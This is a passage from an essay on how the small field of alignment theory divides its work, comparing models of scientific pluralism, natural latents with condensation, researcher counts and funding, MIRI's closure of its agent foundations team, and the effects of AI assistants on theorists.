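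The simulations also give a reason to be careful with very flexible formalisms. Simulated scientists with larger networks could fit their data more closely, including the noise, and so looked more successful than they were. With the largest networks, their choices of whom to copy were no better than chance. A formalism that can represent every known toy problem may impress people for a similar reason, although the comparison is loose because a theorem is not a fit to data. Louis and Dubova warn that their results may have little application to real science, where nobody knows the structure of the truth or how well scientists can represent it. Everyone in a given simulation also followed the same copying strategy, so the simulations couldn't test a community in which some people copy and others explore.

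### Agents that hold two theories at once

In the models discussed so far, a researcher usually commits to one option at a time. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, compare such agents with pluralist ones, which consider several theories at once. Their example is a simplified dispute about combustion, in which a burning solid loses mass according to the phlogiston theory and gains mass according to the oxygen theory. A pluralist agent holds predictions under each theory and a probability that each theory is right, while a monist agent holds only a single running estimate of the measurements. Hallgren and colleagues ran each experiment 50 times.

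In the first simulation, sixteen pluralist agents saw the solid lose mass for 80 rounds and then gain it. They came to favour phlogiston, became uncertain after the change, and then switched to oxygen. A monist agent would adjust its estimate of the mass without registering that the explanation had changed.

In the second, eight agents measured only the gas that the burning solid took up, which both theories predict, and eight measured only the change in mass, which distinguishes the two theories. When agents shared their predictions under each theory but not which theory they preferred, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared their preferences, both groups favoured oxygen.

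The third experiment had four well-informed agents and twenty who received only weak evidence after the change. The twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory within the simulation only when agents shared how strongly they favoured each theory. When agents shared only predictions, the twenty predicted slightly better but changed theory even more slowly than when agents shared nothing. Researchers in different alignment programs could make the same mistake if they tell one another what their formalisms imply but not how confident they are in them, or why.

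Hallgren and colleagues also found that the change of theory spread fastest in networks where every agent was linked to all the others or to one well-informed agent at the centre. It spread more slowly between two tight groups, one of four agents and one of twenty, joined by seven links. In a ring, it was still spreading when the simulation ended. Fragmentation therefore has a drawback that the example of the four medical researchers doesn't show. The barriers that protect a community from a misleading result also slow the spread of a correct one.

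None of this shows that a community of pluralists discovers more. As Hallgren and colleagues point out, their agents don't invent theories or choose experiments, and both theories stay available throughout, so the model doesn't test whether keeping an unpopular one helps. The agents also agree on what the measurements mean, and the model leaves out translation between incompatible vocabularies, which is a large omission for alignment theory. If a theorist who works on natural latents tells an infra-Bayesian colleague that she is 80% confident in her approach, the colleague may not know what would have to be true for the approach to be right, and they have no shared measurements to check it against.

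### What is left when nobody can see the payoff

All these models include a way to eventually tell better options from worse ones. Zollman's uses the number of patients who recover, and Kitcher's assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". Alignment theorists can check whether a proof is valid, but they have no such way to check whether the theorem would help keep a future AI system safe.

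Dropping the assumption from Kitcher's example shows how much depends on it. Suppose both methods produce an answer, right or wrong, and the community has to choose one to act on. If the twenty researchers can't judge the answers, they might as well trust A, the more promising method. After a 12 to 8 split, A's answer is right with probability 0.546, and the work of the eight people on B goes unused. If all twenty had worked on A, the probability would have been 0.589.

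The split is worthwhile only if the community chooses correctly in at least 75% of the cases where one of the answers is right (0.589/0.785 = 0.75). That is slightly better than the roughly 70% it would achieve by always trusting A, its favourite.

The same holds with more options. Suppose thirty theorists could work on six equally promising programs, each with a ceiling of 0.1 and k = 0.2, of which at most one can succeed. With five people in each program, the chance that some program finds the right answer is 0.38, against 0.10 if all thirty work on one. A community that picked among the six answers at random would be right 17% of the time, and dividing does better than concentrating if the community can pick correctly at least 26% of the time. These numbers are invented, and different ones would move the threshold. But the example suggests that dividing can be better even without a decisive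 test, if there is some evidence about which formalism is right and enough theorists who know more than one formalism to weigh it.

Kitcher's treatment of rival theories also shows when the lack of a test becomes fatal. He supposed that two theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, that the community can give both enough people, and that a true theory has a chance p of overcoming its problems by some later date. Dividing then beats putting everyone on the likelier theory if

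p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁,

where u₁ is the value of having everyone develop the true theory from the start and u₂ the smaller value of settling the dispute after dividing. If the theories stand at 0.55 and 0.45, p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁, the left side is 0.25u₁ and the right side 0.1u₁, so the community should divide. If p falls to 0.1, the left side is 0.05u₁, and it should not. Kitcher assumed that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true. Where theorists lack that assurance, p has to include the chance that people can recognise the winner, and in alignment theory that chance could be small.

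Zollman's model applies less well when there is no payoff, because it works entirely through the exchange of trial results. But as in the model, people still learn about an option mainly by working on it. Infra-Bayesianism had no fast learner in 2023, and if everyone had left it for that reason, the 2026 result might not exist. Slow progress in a formalism's first few years is therefore weak evidence against it, like one disappointing trial of a treatment.

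The way transient diversity ends is harder to carry over to alignment theory. In Zollman's simulations, it ends because accumulating results eventually convince everyone. Alignment theorists would need some other reason to stop working on a formalism. If they stop because it looks less successful than its rivals, they risk the errors that Louis and Dubova found. If they stop because other people have left, they risk the accidental lock-in of De Langhe and Greiff's model. A proof that the formalism can't do what its supporters hoped would be a better reason, as would a rival formalism's solution to a problem they had already agreed was important.

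## Whether the formalisms duplicate one another

The models of divided labour treat each method as a separate attempt at the problem. If two programs in alignment theory are doing the same work in different notation, the field is making fewer attempts than it has formalisms. John Wentworth gave some reason to suspect this at the end of 2022, when he wrote that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, had all come to work on roughly the same problem by early that year.

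### Three researchers and one problem

Wentworth called the problem abstraction, or ontology identification. An AI will have its own model of the world, built from whatever variables suited its training. People need to know which part, if any, corresponds to a human concept such as "tree". Wentworth thought that when researchers converge on a problem like this, a paradigm is usually starting to form.

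When a commenter asked which part of Garrabrant's work Wentworth meant, he replied that Garrabrant had not published much on the topic yet. The two had discussed it in a comment thread and sometimes in person, but not lately, and Wentworth did not know what Garrabrant had been doing for the past few months. So for one of the three researchers, the evidence of convergence was mostly private conversation. Another commenter agreed that Wentworth and Christiano's group shared a core idea, the mismatch between two minds' categories, but thought their approaches were quite different because Wentworth relied much more on mathematical definitions.

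Wentworth thinks the convergence happens because abstraction blocks many different routes to alignment. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) gives the example of defining an agent that copies itself, such as a bacterium. The definition has to pick out bacteria in a simulation of low-level physics and allow for copies that differ in a few atoms. He thinks most of the difficulty is in stating what makes one thing a copy of another, which is a question about abstraction. Someone trying to read the concepts inside a neural network faces the same question. If he is right, researchers who start far apart should keep arriving at this problem, and their doing so is evidence that it matters.

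The strength of that evidence depends on whether the three researchers reached the problem independently. Suppose each would settle on it with probability 0.5 if it is central and 0.1 if it is not. Three independent arrivals are then 125 times as likely if the problem is central (0.5³ against 0.1³). If one researcher reached it first and the other two would have followed him whether or not it was central, the ratio is only 5. Wentworth and Garrabrant had talked about the topic, so the actual ratio is probably between 5 and 125. Wentworth also said, in the same discussion, that one way he could steer the field was to make it publicly known that useful lines of research were converging. This gave him a reason to announce convergence early, though he may well have been right about it.

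Having three people work on a central problem is wasteful only if two of them unknowingly prove the same theorem or fail in the same way, and finding out whether they have requires comparing their results.

### Natural latents and condensation

The best pair to check for duplication is Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents and Sam Eisenstat's condensation. Both are theories of which latent variables different minds will share, and both use entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a variable's value.

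As before, a natural latent Λ makes the observations X₁, …, Xₙ independent given its value (mediation), and each observation determines it (redundancy, or H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i). Wentworth and Lorell give a short argument for why such latents translate. Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies only mediation. Bob's latent must contain whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common, or they would still be dependent given its value. Each observation determines Alice's latent, so her latent is part of what they have in common, and Bob can work it out from his own. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent. If he can work out Alice's latent whichever he uses, each observation must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

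A condensation assigns a latent Y_S to each group S of observations, though many of these can be empty. It must be possible to rebuild each observation from the latents of the groups that contain it. To answer a question about a set A of observations, one reads every latent whose group overlaps A, which costs

cost(A) = Σ H(Y_S | the latents of all larger groups containing S), summed over every S that overlaps A.

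This can never be less than H(X_A), the information in the observations themselves. The condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every A. Eisenstat proved that, given two perfect condensations of the same observations and any group S, the latents of S and of all groups containing S, taken together, in one condensation determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa.

Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) contains an example that fits both theories. A coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools, and each word is then either cat or dog, or either hammer or saw. Each word carries 2 bits, and the three together carry 4. The topic is a natural latent, because any word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. The best condensation stores the topic once, under all three words, and the remaining choice for each word under that word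 alone. Answering a question about words 1 and 2 then requires reading 3 bits, which is exactly what they contain. If each word were stored whole, it would require reading 4 bits, because the topic would be read twice.

Natural latents and condensation both identify a text's topic. Condensation also keeps the choices specific to each word, which natural latents leave out, as Demski noted in *Condensation*.

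Natural latents and condensation give different results when observations share information at more than one level. Suppose four words share a topic, words 1 and 2 share a language (English or French), and words 3 and 4 share a language chosen independently of the first. Each word is then one of two possible words for its topic and language. No exact natural latent exists over all four words, because the topic is the most that every word reveals, and given the topic, words 1 and 2 still depend on each other through their language. Smaller sets do have natural latents, such as the topic and language for words 1 and 2, and the topic alone for words 1 and 3. A single perfect condensation represents all of this by assigning the topic to all four words, each language to its pair, and each remaining choice between two words to the word it determines.

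*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, posted in March 2026, contains the general theorems. Any natural latent yields a condensation, with up to twice the error if the latent is only approximately natural. Conversely, a condensation yields a natural latent for any set of observations that has no finer shared structure inside it. Where there is finer structure, it yields only a weak natural latent, which can be determined from the observations even when any one of them is left out. In the example, the weak natural latent is the topic plus both languages, since any three of the four words reveal all of it.

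The post also derives one agreement theorem from the other. Two natural latents over the same observations can each be turned into a condensation by assigning the latent to the full set of observations, which is the top level. Eisenstat's theorem implies that the two condensations' latents at and above any given level determine each other. Since nothing lies above the top level, the two natural latents determine each other, as Wentworth and Lorell had proved directly.

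This derivation does not cover Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem, which puts weaker conditions on Bob's latent. In the three-word example, he can use word 1 as his latent, and Alice can still be sure that he knows the topic. But filing word 1 under all three words makes a bad condensation, because answering a question about word 2 alone would require reading 3 bits when word 2 contains only 2. A theorem about two perfect condensations therefore does not apply to Bob, while the theorem about natural latents does.

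Eisenstat's theorem also guarantees less agreement about individual concepts. In the four-word example, someone could file under words 1 and 2 a bit that is 1 if they are English animal words or French tool words, and 0 otherwise. This bit and the topic together determine the language, so the condensation is still perfect. Two people who condense perfectly will share the topic and the pair of topic and language, but they need not both have a concept of language.

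Of the three ways formalisms can relate, the two theories are notational variants when all the observations share one variable and nothing else. Beyond that case, condensation describes layered structure that a single natural latent can't, and natural latents give a guarantee that requires less of the other mind. The theories are not rivals, since they don't contradict each other in any of these cases. According to Demski, Eisenstat does see a philosophical difference, because he thinks Wentworth's theory supposes one universally correct way to represent the world and would rather explain how agents come to share concepts without supposing that. But Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, because it too gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

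The theories also fail in some of the same cases. Suppose two coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, yet any two determine the third. No variable can be worked out from each of the three alone, so there is no natural latent. There is no perfect condensation either, since storing the three separately takes 3 bits when they contain only 2, and every other arrangement uses more bits than necessary to answer some question. Demski notes that for some data no condensation is even approximately perfect.

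Both theories also depend on different minds having similar observations. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), by Wentworth and Lorell, argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how a human mind is built, and that an AI with a different architecture might have no natural use for them. This objection would apply to condensation as much as to natural latents, which matters more than the difference in their theorems when deciding whether to count them as separate bets.

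Eisenstat's paper mentions that its motivation resembles Wentworth's, and in late 2025 a commenter on Demski's review said that the notebooks sounded extremely similar to an existing version of natural latents. But according to the March 2026 post, nobody had compared the two mathematically before. The work came out of a research residency, and Daniel C, who co-wrote the post, is a master's student in applied mathematics. The post takes about ten minutes to read. The earlier guess of 1,000 hours for a translation is therefore probably far too high for two theories this close, and it seems the translation hadn't been done mainly because nobody had tried.

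The second theory was worth inventing if its extra structure proves useful, but the evidence on that is thin. Kirchner computed condensation scores on small language models, apparently for the first time, to compare two ways of extracting concepts from a model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders extract many features that are each active only rarely, while principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation. The autoencoder did better on artificial data with seven planted concepts, getting 86% of the way to the best possible score, and on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better when the shared concept was which of fifty words had come first, because the autoencoder used each of its few features for a single word.

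So the score can distinguish between methods, but Kirchner did not test the theorem that two good condensations agree, or compare condensation with natural latents on the same network. Wentworth reported that his early attempts to compute natural abstractions basically failed in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, but that a local version worked quite well in a network that generates images. If applying both theories to the same large model yielded the same concepts, that would confirm more than their agreement on paper does, because their assumptions overlap so much.

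Eisenstat's list of open problems, *Research directions in condensation*, gives one reason to keep developing the more general theory. One example there is a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one at each step. Two observers summarise the walk by its positions at different steps, so no concept of one matches any single concept of the other. But someone who knows the positions at steps 480 and 520 can estimate the position at step 500 to within about 3, compared with about 22 for someone who knows only the starting point. A few of one observer's concepts therefore roughly determine each of the other's. Eisenstat wants theorems about this looser type of agreement, which may be the usual type outside toy examples.

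### Borrowing from singular learning theory

Researchers who know about other programs can borrow tools from them and save some work. In their 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell divide their research into two parts. The first studies which summaries of a physical system any observer would need. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon destroy all predictive information except the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. The second studies how trained neural networks come to represent patterns in the data. For this part, they say that singular learning theory, "or something like it", is probably a necessary foundational tool.

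They borrow a way of thinking more than a set of theorems. They say the theory does not answer their main question, how a network represents the structure of its environment, and they suggest that a reader who wants only the mental picture is better off watching a video than reading much of the theory.

A commenter on the update thought even the picture was probably wrong. In its basic form, singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which in effect weighs every possible setting of a network's parameters. Real training methods such as stochastic gradient descent move step by step and use information only about settings near the current one. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and none helps until all are in place. A local method would have to find it by chance, which the commenter estimates would take on the order of e^(1000c) steps for some constant c. If the method could learn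 the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time would be on the order of e^(50c). With c at 0.1, learning twenty such pieces takes about 3,000 steps in all, while finding the whole solution at once takes more than 10⁴³.

On this view, whether training will find a solution depends on how wide the routes to it are from other parts of the landscape, so the flatness around the solution is not enough to predict this. The commenter had not worked this out in detail and still considered the basic theory a good starting point.

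If the commenter is right, someone would have to extend singular learning theory to local learning before joining it with natural latents. But there is little sign that the two duplicate each other. Work on natural latents is about what there is in the world for a network to learn, while singular learning theory is about which solutions training favours, and answering one question leaves the other open.

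### Disagreements that a common notation would leave in place

Other programs differ in ways that no translation theorem would remove. A researcher working under Adam Shimi compared four approaches to inner alignment (whether a trained system adopts the goal it was trained on) and traced many of their differences to two questions.

Researchers disagree about how precise a theory of rational agency can be. Some think it can help people ask better questions but not much more. Others, including most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in one researcher's estimate, think it can be precise enough to support one particular way of building safe AI. Wentworth expects it to be precise enough to align an AI however people build it, so he is more interested in a theory of the agents that already exist than in a theory of ideal ones.

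Infra-Bayesianism and natural latents differ roughly in which systems their results are meant to cover. An infra-Bayesian guarantee concerns an agent that follows the theory's rule, so it is most useful to someone who expects to build or obtain such an agent. A theorem about natural latents is supposed to help people understand whatever system a developer trains. Someone who thinks theory can only sharpen questions might find both interesting without relying on either.

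The other question is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. If an AI keeps reaching the same result however people obstruct it, does it contain something like a stored goal and a search for ways to reach it? Wentworth hopes to find the part of an AI that represents its goal and point that part at something better, which works only if such a part exists. Researchers who run experiments on how systems generalise often treat a system as an agent whenever that helps predict what it does, without assuming anything about its internal structure. They could accept every theorem about natural latents and still doubt Wentworth's plan. The researcher who made the comparison warned that this second question was not well posed, and that the positions on it do not fall along a single scale.

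The same comparison also contains a disagreement that is partly about the meaning of "outer alignment", which is roughly whether the goal that designers train for is the right one. Suppose a program is trained to reach a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a level. It learns to run right, and when someone moves the coin, the program runs past it. Researchers who run experiments on generalisation test for outer alignment by asking whether the system received any bad feedback on its training data. This program received none, so by their test the training goal was fine and the fault lies in what the program learned. Wentworth's standard is that the best possible performer on the training objective must do what people want in every situation. A program that always runs right performs perfectly on the training levels, so by this standard the objective was wrong.

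Both sides can predict that the program will miss the coin, but they differ about where to look for a remedy. Two people who each report a result about "outer alignment" may be talking about different things, and a keyword search for repeated work would wrongly count their results as the same topic.

### The documented cases and the ones that nobody would notice

The clearest documented overlap among the six programs is between the natural latents and condensation theorems, and Eisenstat knew of the similarity when he published. Garrabrant's factored space models overlap with Pearl's causal graphs by design. Wentworth's three-way convergence was on a problem, not a result. In none of these cases did two alignment programs unknowingly prove the same theorem.

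There is more room for unnoticed repetition between alignment theory and the rest of machine learning, where people study when data determine the hidden variables behind them under the name "identifiability". *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) considers two models that make the same predictions under a range of conditions. It proves that if the distribution of the latent variables differs enough between conditions, and some other assumptions hold, the models must share some of their latents one for one, apart from order and labelling, and the rest as a single block. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires, 2026) treats extracting concepts from neural networks as the same type of problem and gives a general identifiability theorem.

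These theorems address Wentworth and Lorell's question of when two models with the same predictions must have the same concepts, but they start from different assumptions. The 2025 theorem derives uniqueness from variation between conditions, while Wentworth and Lorell derive it from redundancy within one distribution. This looks more like independent support than repetition, but a student who searched only for "natural latents" would probably miss these theorems.

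Repetition inside the field is hard to rule out. Some of the relevant work is unpublished, as Garrabrant's was in 2022, so only people in a few conversations could compare it with anything. Definitions also change. Eisenstat says that he has defined almost perfect condensation, one of his central concepts, somewhat differently in different places and that there is no good reference for it yet. Researchers also may not mention closely related work even when it is public. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 update says one could reasonably argue that natural latents are the only rigorous foothold on natural abstraction so far. It does not mention condensation, which Eisenstat had published that year. They may have read the theory and not thought it a foothold, but a newcomer who started from their update would not learn that there was another theory to compare.

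Deciding whether two formalisms are the same requires a definition of "the same", and a reasonable definition can miss obvious cases. A commenter on Demski's review pointed out that under the condensation paper's definition, two sets of variables are equivalent only if they have the same number of members. Adding a variable that never changes therefore produces a set that is not equivalent to the original, even though the variable adds no information.

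## How scarce theorists are, and whether AI assistants change that

Repeated work and unchecked proofs harm a field more when it has few people. Both sides of the argument over formalisms assume that alignment theory has a few dozen people. Published counts roughly support this, but there are hardly any figures on funding.

### People and money

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates how many full-time-equivalent people worked on each agenda in the year to November 2025. It also lists each agenda's papers, posts and known funders.

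| Agenda | Estimated people | Outputs listed | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (infra-Bayesianism) | 3 | 6 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AISI, Coefficient Giving |
| Natural abstractions (natural latents, condensation, factored space models) | 1–10 | 10 | none |
| Agent foundations (general) | no estimate | 10 | none |
| Tiling agents (which properties survive when an agent modifies itself) | 1–10 | 4 | none |
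| Heuristic explanations (predicting a network's behaviour without sampling it) | 1–10 | 5 | none |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety method works given enough resources) | 5–10 | 4 | UK AISI |
| Behaviour alignment theory (formal predictions about powerful agents) | 1–10 | 10 | none |
| Other work on accepting correction | 1–10 | 9 | none |
| High-actuation spaces (describing an AI's goals independently of its hardware) | 1–10 | 7 | none |
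| Learning dynamics (singular learning theory) | 10–50 | 14 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |

The compilers file learning dynamics under interpretability. The eight theory agendas that have an estimate add up to between 14 and 73 people. Some people appear more than once, such as Abram Demski (agent foundations and tiling agents) and Wentworth and Lorell (natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory). Three of the six formalisms described at the start share one entry of at most ten people, or about three each. Causal influence diagrams have no estimate, only a Causal Incentives Working Group listed among Google DeepMind's safety teams.

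These numbers are uncertain. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and say they specialize in almost none of the research they cover. A commenter whose work was in the list found that the three papers in that entry had made-up titles, although the links led to real papers. The output counts are also uncertain, since one of the six outputs listed for the learning-theoretic agenda is an index page of posts on infra-Bayesianism.

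*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts people at organisations instead, and finds about 620 in technical safety. Only eight work at organisations classed as agent foundations: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL, which pursues the learning-theoretic agenda, and one at Orthogonal. Adding the Alignment Research Center (four) and Timaeus (eight) gives 20, about 3% of the total. The technical field had roughly doubled over three years, from an earlier estimate of 300.

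The author found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated their size from their websites. As one critic pointed out, this method misses people who work on safety at universities or anywhere else that doesn't call itself a safety organisation. Apart Research appears in the table twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The larger problem for theory is that the count leaves out most independent researchers, and many theorists are independent. Twenty is therefore probably too low, while 73 comes from taking the top of every range and counting some people twice. "A few dozen" is a fair summary, but it is too imprecise for an argument that depends on whether the number is 25 or 60.

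Funding is harder to trace. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* was meant to help funders see what had already been funded and with how much money, but it says this "proves to be hard". A year later, the compilers said they did not collate funding figures, and they name funders for only two of the nine theory agendas. One of the posts they list announces $40 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for technical safety research in 21 areas, but that total doesn't show how much went to theory.

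### What happened when MIRI closed its team

Critics of variety say it splits talent. That is a reason to have fewer programs only if people would join another program when theirs closed. The best-documented test is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which made agent foundations its focus in 2013. Before that program closed, its researchers were already choosing their own separate paths. MIRI's research leadership thought that these paths were worth funding, but that none was promising enough to concentrate on.

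MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy were now its top priority, though it still supported technical research. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that it had decided parting ways with its agent foundations team "made the most sense". The team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers.

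Demski described the same events more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), writing that MIRI had eliminated the team and that more than a month later he had no job or funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision that led to this, and later on applying for grants and jobs. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work. He planned to keep working on tiling agents, which he described as the question of when one intelligence can trust another, including its own modified successor.

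Demski and Garrabrant therefore kept working on their own subjects after losing their employer. Neither moved to a larger program, though Demski was looking for work and could have done so. They also kept talking to each other. The spring 2025 conversation at Carnegie Mellon that Demski found so usable, which he describes in *Research Reflections*, was between two members of the closed team.

The case is limited evidence, because MIRI stopped supporting people rather than rejecting a formalism. Someone with a secure offer from another program might have accepted it, and two researchers with more than a decade in the subject are probably among the least likely to switch. The case is better evidence that researchers lose time when a program closes than that they would never switch. It also suggests that jobs may be scarcer than talent. A commenter on MIRI's announcement asked how Garrabrant,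 Demski and the others were going to eat, and why an organisation campaigning for a pause in AI development would not sponsor the research that a pause is supposed to allow time for.

The case for merging programs depends heavily on how many displaced theorists join the remaining groups. In the earlier example of thirty theorists in ten groups of three, closing five groups displaces fifteen people. If all of them join the remaining groups, each group has six members and catches 87% of mistakes, up from 40%. If only five do, each group has four members and catches 64%, and the other ten theorists work alone or leave. If none do, the remaining groups still catch 40%, and the field has lost half its programs.

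More recently, an employer has recruited from different research programs without asking anyone to switch. In 2026 an agent foundations group joined Resolution, whose founders came from UK AISI and the singular learning theory startup Timaeus. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the group says it wants to continue the tradition around MIRI that produced factored space models, logical induction (a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) and other work. Its members were glad to join researchers who share their love of theory, but they did not want this to count as endorsing everything else at Resolution, and they expected to disagree at times about research priorities. People in different programs can now check one another's proofs more easily, which is much of what critics want from merging the programs.

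If established theorists rarely switch, newcomers largely determine how the field is divided. AFFINE's seminar had thirty participants, more than the twenty people at the five theory organisations counted above, although some participants intended to work in governance or public communication. The organisers found that there were too few good mentors, so they built an app on which participants could offer to explain topics to one another. The shortage may matter more to small programs than to large ones, since a program of three has at most three people who can teach its formalism.

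### What AI assistants can do for a theorist

A shortage of theorists matters less if software can do some of their work, and AFFINE's organisers think it already can in technical mathematics. They quote Demski as saying that Claude 4.8, an Anthropic model released in 2026, had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, because he could now keep going and keep making progress. They had the impression that the later Claude Fable was much better still at technical mathematics. Both are user reports without measurements.

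The organisers distinguish this from finding frames, the concepts and definitions needed to state a problem precisely. They expect models to keep improving faster at "in-frame" research, because developers can reward a model for a correct proof much more easily than for a good question. They also think it is very hard to judge intellectual work you could not do yourself. If they are right, progress will depend on the few people who understand the alignment problem well enough to tell whether a definition captures it. Demski's remark supports only the first half of this, because he described the progress he could make, not its limits.

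The 2025 review tried using an AI to revise its taxonomy of agendas from the bottom up to fit the papers collected, a task that resembles finding frames. The results weren't very good, and neither were those from automated clustering. Software helped with the routine work of filtering more than 3,000 links, but it left out enough that the team went through them again by hand. The attempt used 2025 models and should be repeated, because it bears directly on whether an automatic index could show theorists which programs overlap.

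### What cheaper labour would change

If assistants do even the routine half of theoretical work, a small program becomes easier to defend. In Kitcher's formula, an assistant that multiplies each person's output also multiplies k. Making the twenty researchers about 1.75 times as productive would raise k from 0.02 to 0.035, the point at which they should start to divide between the two methods. Assistants would not raise either method's ceiling, though, because more proofs don't help a theory whose definitions miss the problem. They may also help some formalisms more than others. Much more mathematics has been published on ordinary probability than on infra-Bayesian sets, so a model trained on that work may be better at ordinary probability.

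Proof checking should help small groups most. Suppose half of a research program's mistakes are faulty steps in proofs, half are definitions that don't fit the alignment problem, and software catches all the faulty steps. A group of three then catches 70% of all mistakes and a group of six about 94%, which halves the larger group's advantage. The larger group keeps the rest of its advantage because people still have to notice when a correct theorem uses a definition that doesn't fit the problem.

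Translation would also take less time. Of the 1,000 hours guessed earlier for each translation theorem, about 100 would be spent understanding the other program. If assistants did everything else, linking each pair of eight formalisms directly would take 2,800 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work, against 7,000 for linking them through a hub without assistants. This weakens the case for a shared formalism, since much of its appeal was that it saved labour. But the remaining hours would have to come from people who understand two programs, the scarcest people in the field. Labour is also not always the obstacle, as the delay in comparing natural latents with condensation suggests.

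### Whether shared tools would make theorists alike

The opposite worry is that theorists who rely on the same few assistants will start to make the same choices. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated this in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. They took up Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's earlier concern that scientists who share AI tools may believe they are exploring a subject broadly while converging on the part that suits the tools.

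In the simulation, a research strategy consists of twenty yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to adopt a certain assumption. How much each decision contributes depends on five or nine of the others, so a change that helps one researcher can hurt another who has made different choices. There are 100 researchers, and each can explore only five, ten or fifteen of the twenty decisions alone. In each round, a researcher may copy her most successful neighbour, try changing one decision, or ask an AI. She adopts a change only if it improves her overall result, but the attempt uses up the round even if she rejects it.

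The AI can advise on only ten of the decisions. In the basic version, it tells everyone to set those ten the way the community's most successful researcher has, regardless of how the person asking has made the other ten. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how far the two sets of ten depend on each other and how often people asked the AI. They ran each combination 1,000 times, alongside communities that had no AI.

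Uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies in every setting, by 25% on average. Whether this did harm depended on the problem. When at least 80% of the dependencies stayed within each half, people who used the AI lightly or moderately ended up with better strategies than people without it. When 70% or fewer did, the AI brought negligible benefits at best, and heavy use made the community worse off. Some communities settled too early on a strategy that was only locally good. In others, the advice didn't fit the rest of people's choices, and they spent rounds asking for it instead of exploring.

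The AI's effect also depended on how many decisions each researcher could explore. Communities whose members could each explore fifteen often did better with the AI at first but worse in the end, while those whose members could explore only five kept a small advantage. After the first tenth of the rounds, the AI would have looked like a success in both kinds of community.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first recommended the settings of a researcher chosen at random from the top tenth. With this change, advice stayed beneficial under heavier use when the halves were fully independent, but the change didn't help when they were entangled. The second told each researcher which single change among the ten would most improve her own strategy. This personalised advice helped across a much wider range of problems and, when used lightly, preserved variety or even increased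 it slightly. It is a demanding ideal, because the AI has to know the researcher's whole strategy and work out what would improve it. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did slightly worse but showed the same pattern.

For alignment theory, the ten decisions that an AI can advise on might include proof techniques, choice of lemmas and notation, and the other ten might include what counts as an agent, which assumptions to accept and which problem to solve. The two halves seem to depend on each other. Proofs about an agent with a set of probability distributions need different methods from proofs about an agent with a single distribution, so a theorist who adopts the method that is most successful elsewhere may find that it works only if she changes her definition of an agent. Uniform advice did harm in that setting. However, most theorists know only one formalism well, so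 they resemble the narrow specialists, who still got some benefit.

The simulation is probably too favorable to AI in one respect, because its researchers always know whether a change has improved their strategy and reject advice that would make it worse. An alignment theorist can tell whether a suggested method gives a valid proof, but not whether adopting it has moved her closer to a safe AI. She could accept many suggestions that each made her theorems easier to prove, and end up working on a different problem from the one she began with.

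How theorists use the time they save also matters. In a further test, personalised AI helped markedly more when researchers focused their own exploration on the ten decisions it couldn't advise on, and less when they focused on the ten it could. If assistants take over proofs, this is a reason for theorists to spend more time on definitions and assumptions. But assistants also make it easier to write another paper in the existing formalism, and grants and hiring mostly reward papers.

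## How other sciences with several formalisms fared

Agent foundations has been an organised subject for little more than a decade, which is too short to see what happens to a field that keeps several formalisms. The outcomes are easier to examine in older sciences, some of which have kept several formalisms or theories for much longer, while others gave theirs up.

### Concurrency theory

Concurrency theory is the mathematics of processes that run at the same time and interact, such as programs sharing a printer or computers on a network. It resembles alignment theory more than most sciences do because its researchers also work mainly by choosing definitions and proving theorems about them. Four of its formalisms have coexisted for decades.

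- Petri nets, which Carl Adam Petri introduced in the 1960s, start from events and the local conditions they need. A net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. Two transitions that need different tokens are independent.
- CSP (communicating sequential processes), by Tony Hoare, starts from events in which several processes take part together. Its standard theory describes a process by the sequences of events it can perform and the events it can refuse after each sequence.
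- CCS (the calculus of communicating systems), which Robin Milner published in 1980, starts from single actions and the handshake between a sender and a receiver. It describes a process by what it can do next and what it then becomes.
- The pi-calculus, which Milner and two colleagues developed around 1990, lets processes send each other the names of channels, so the connections between them can change. This suits a mobile phone that moves from one mast to another.

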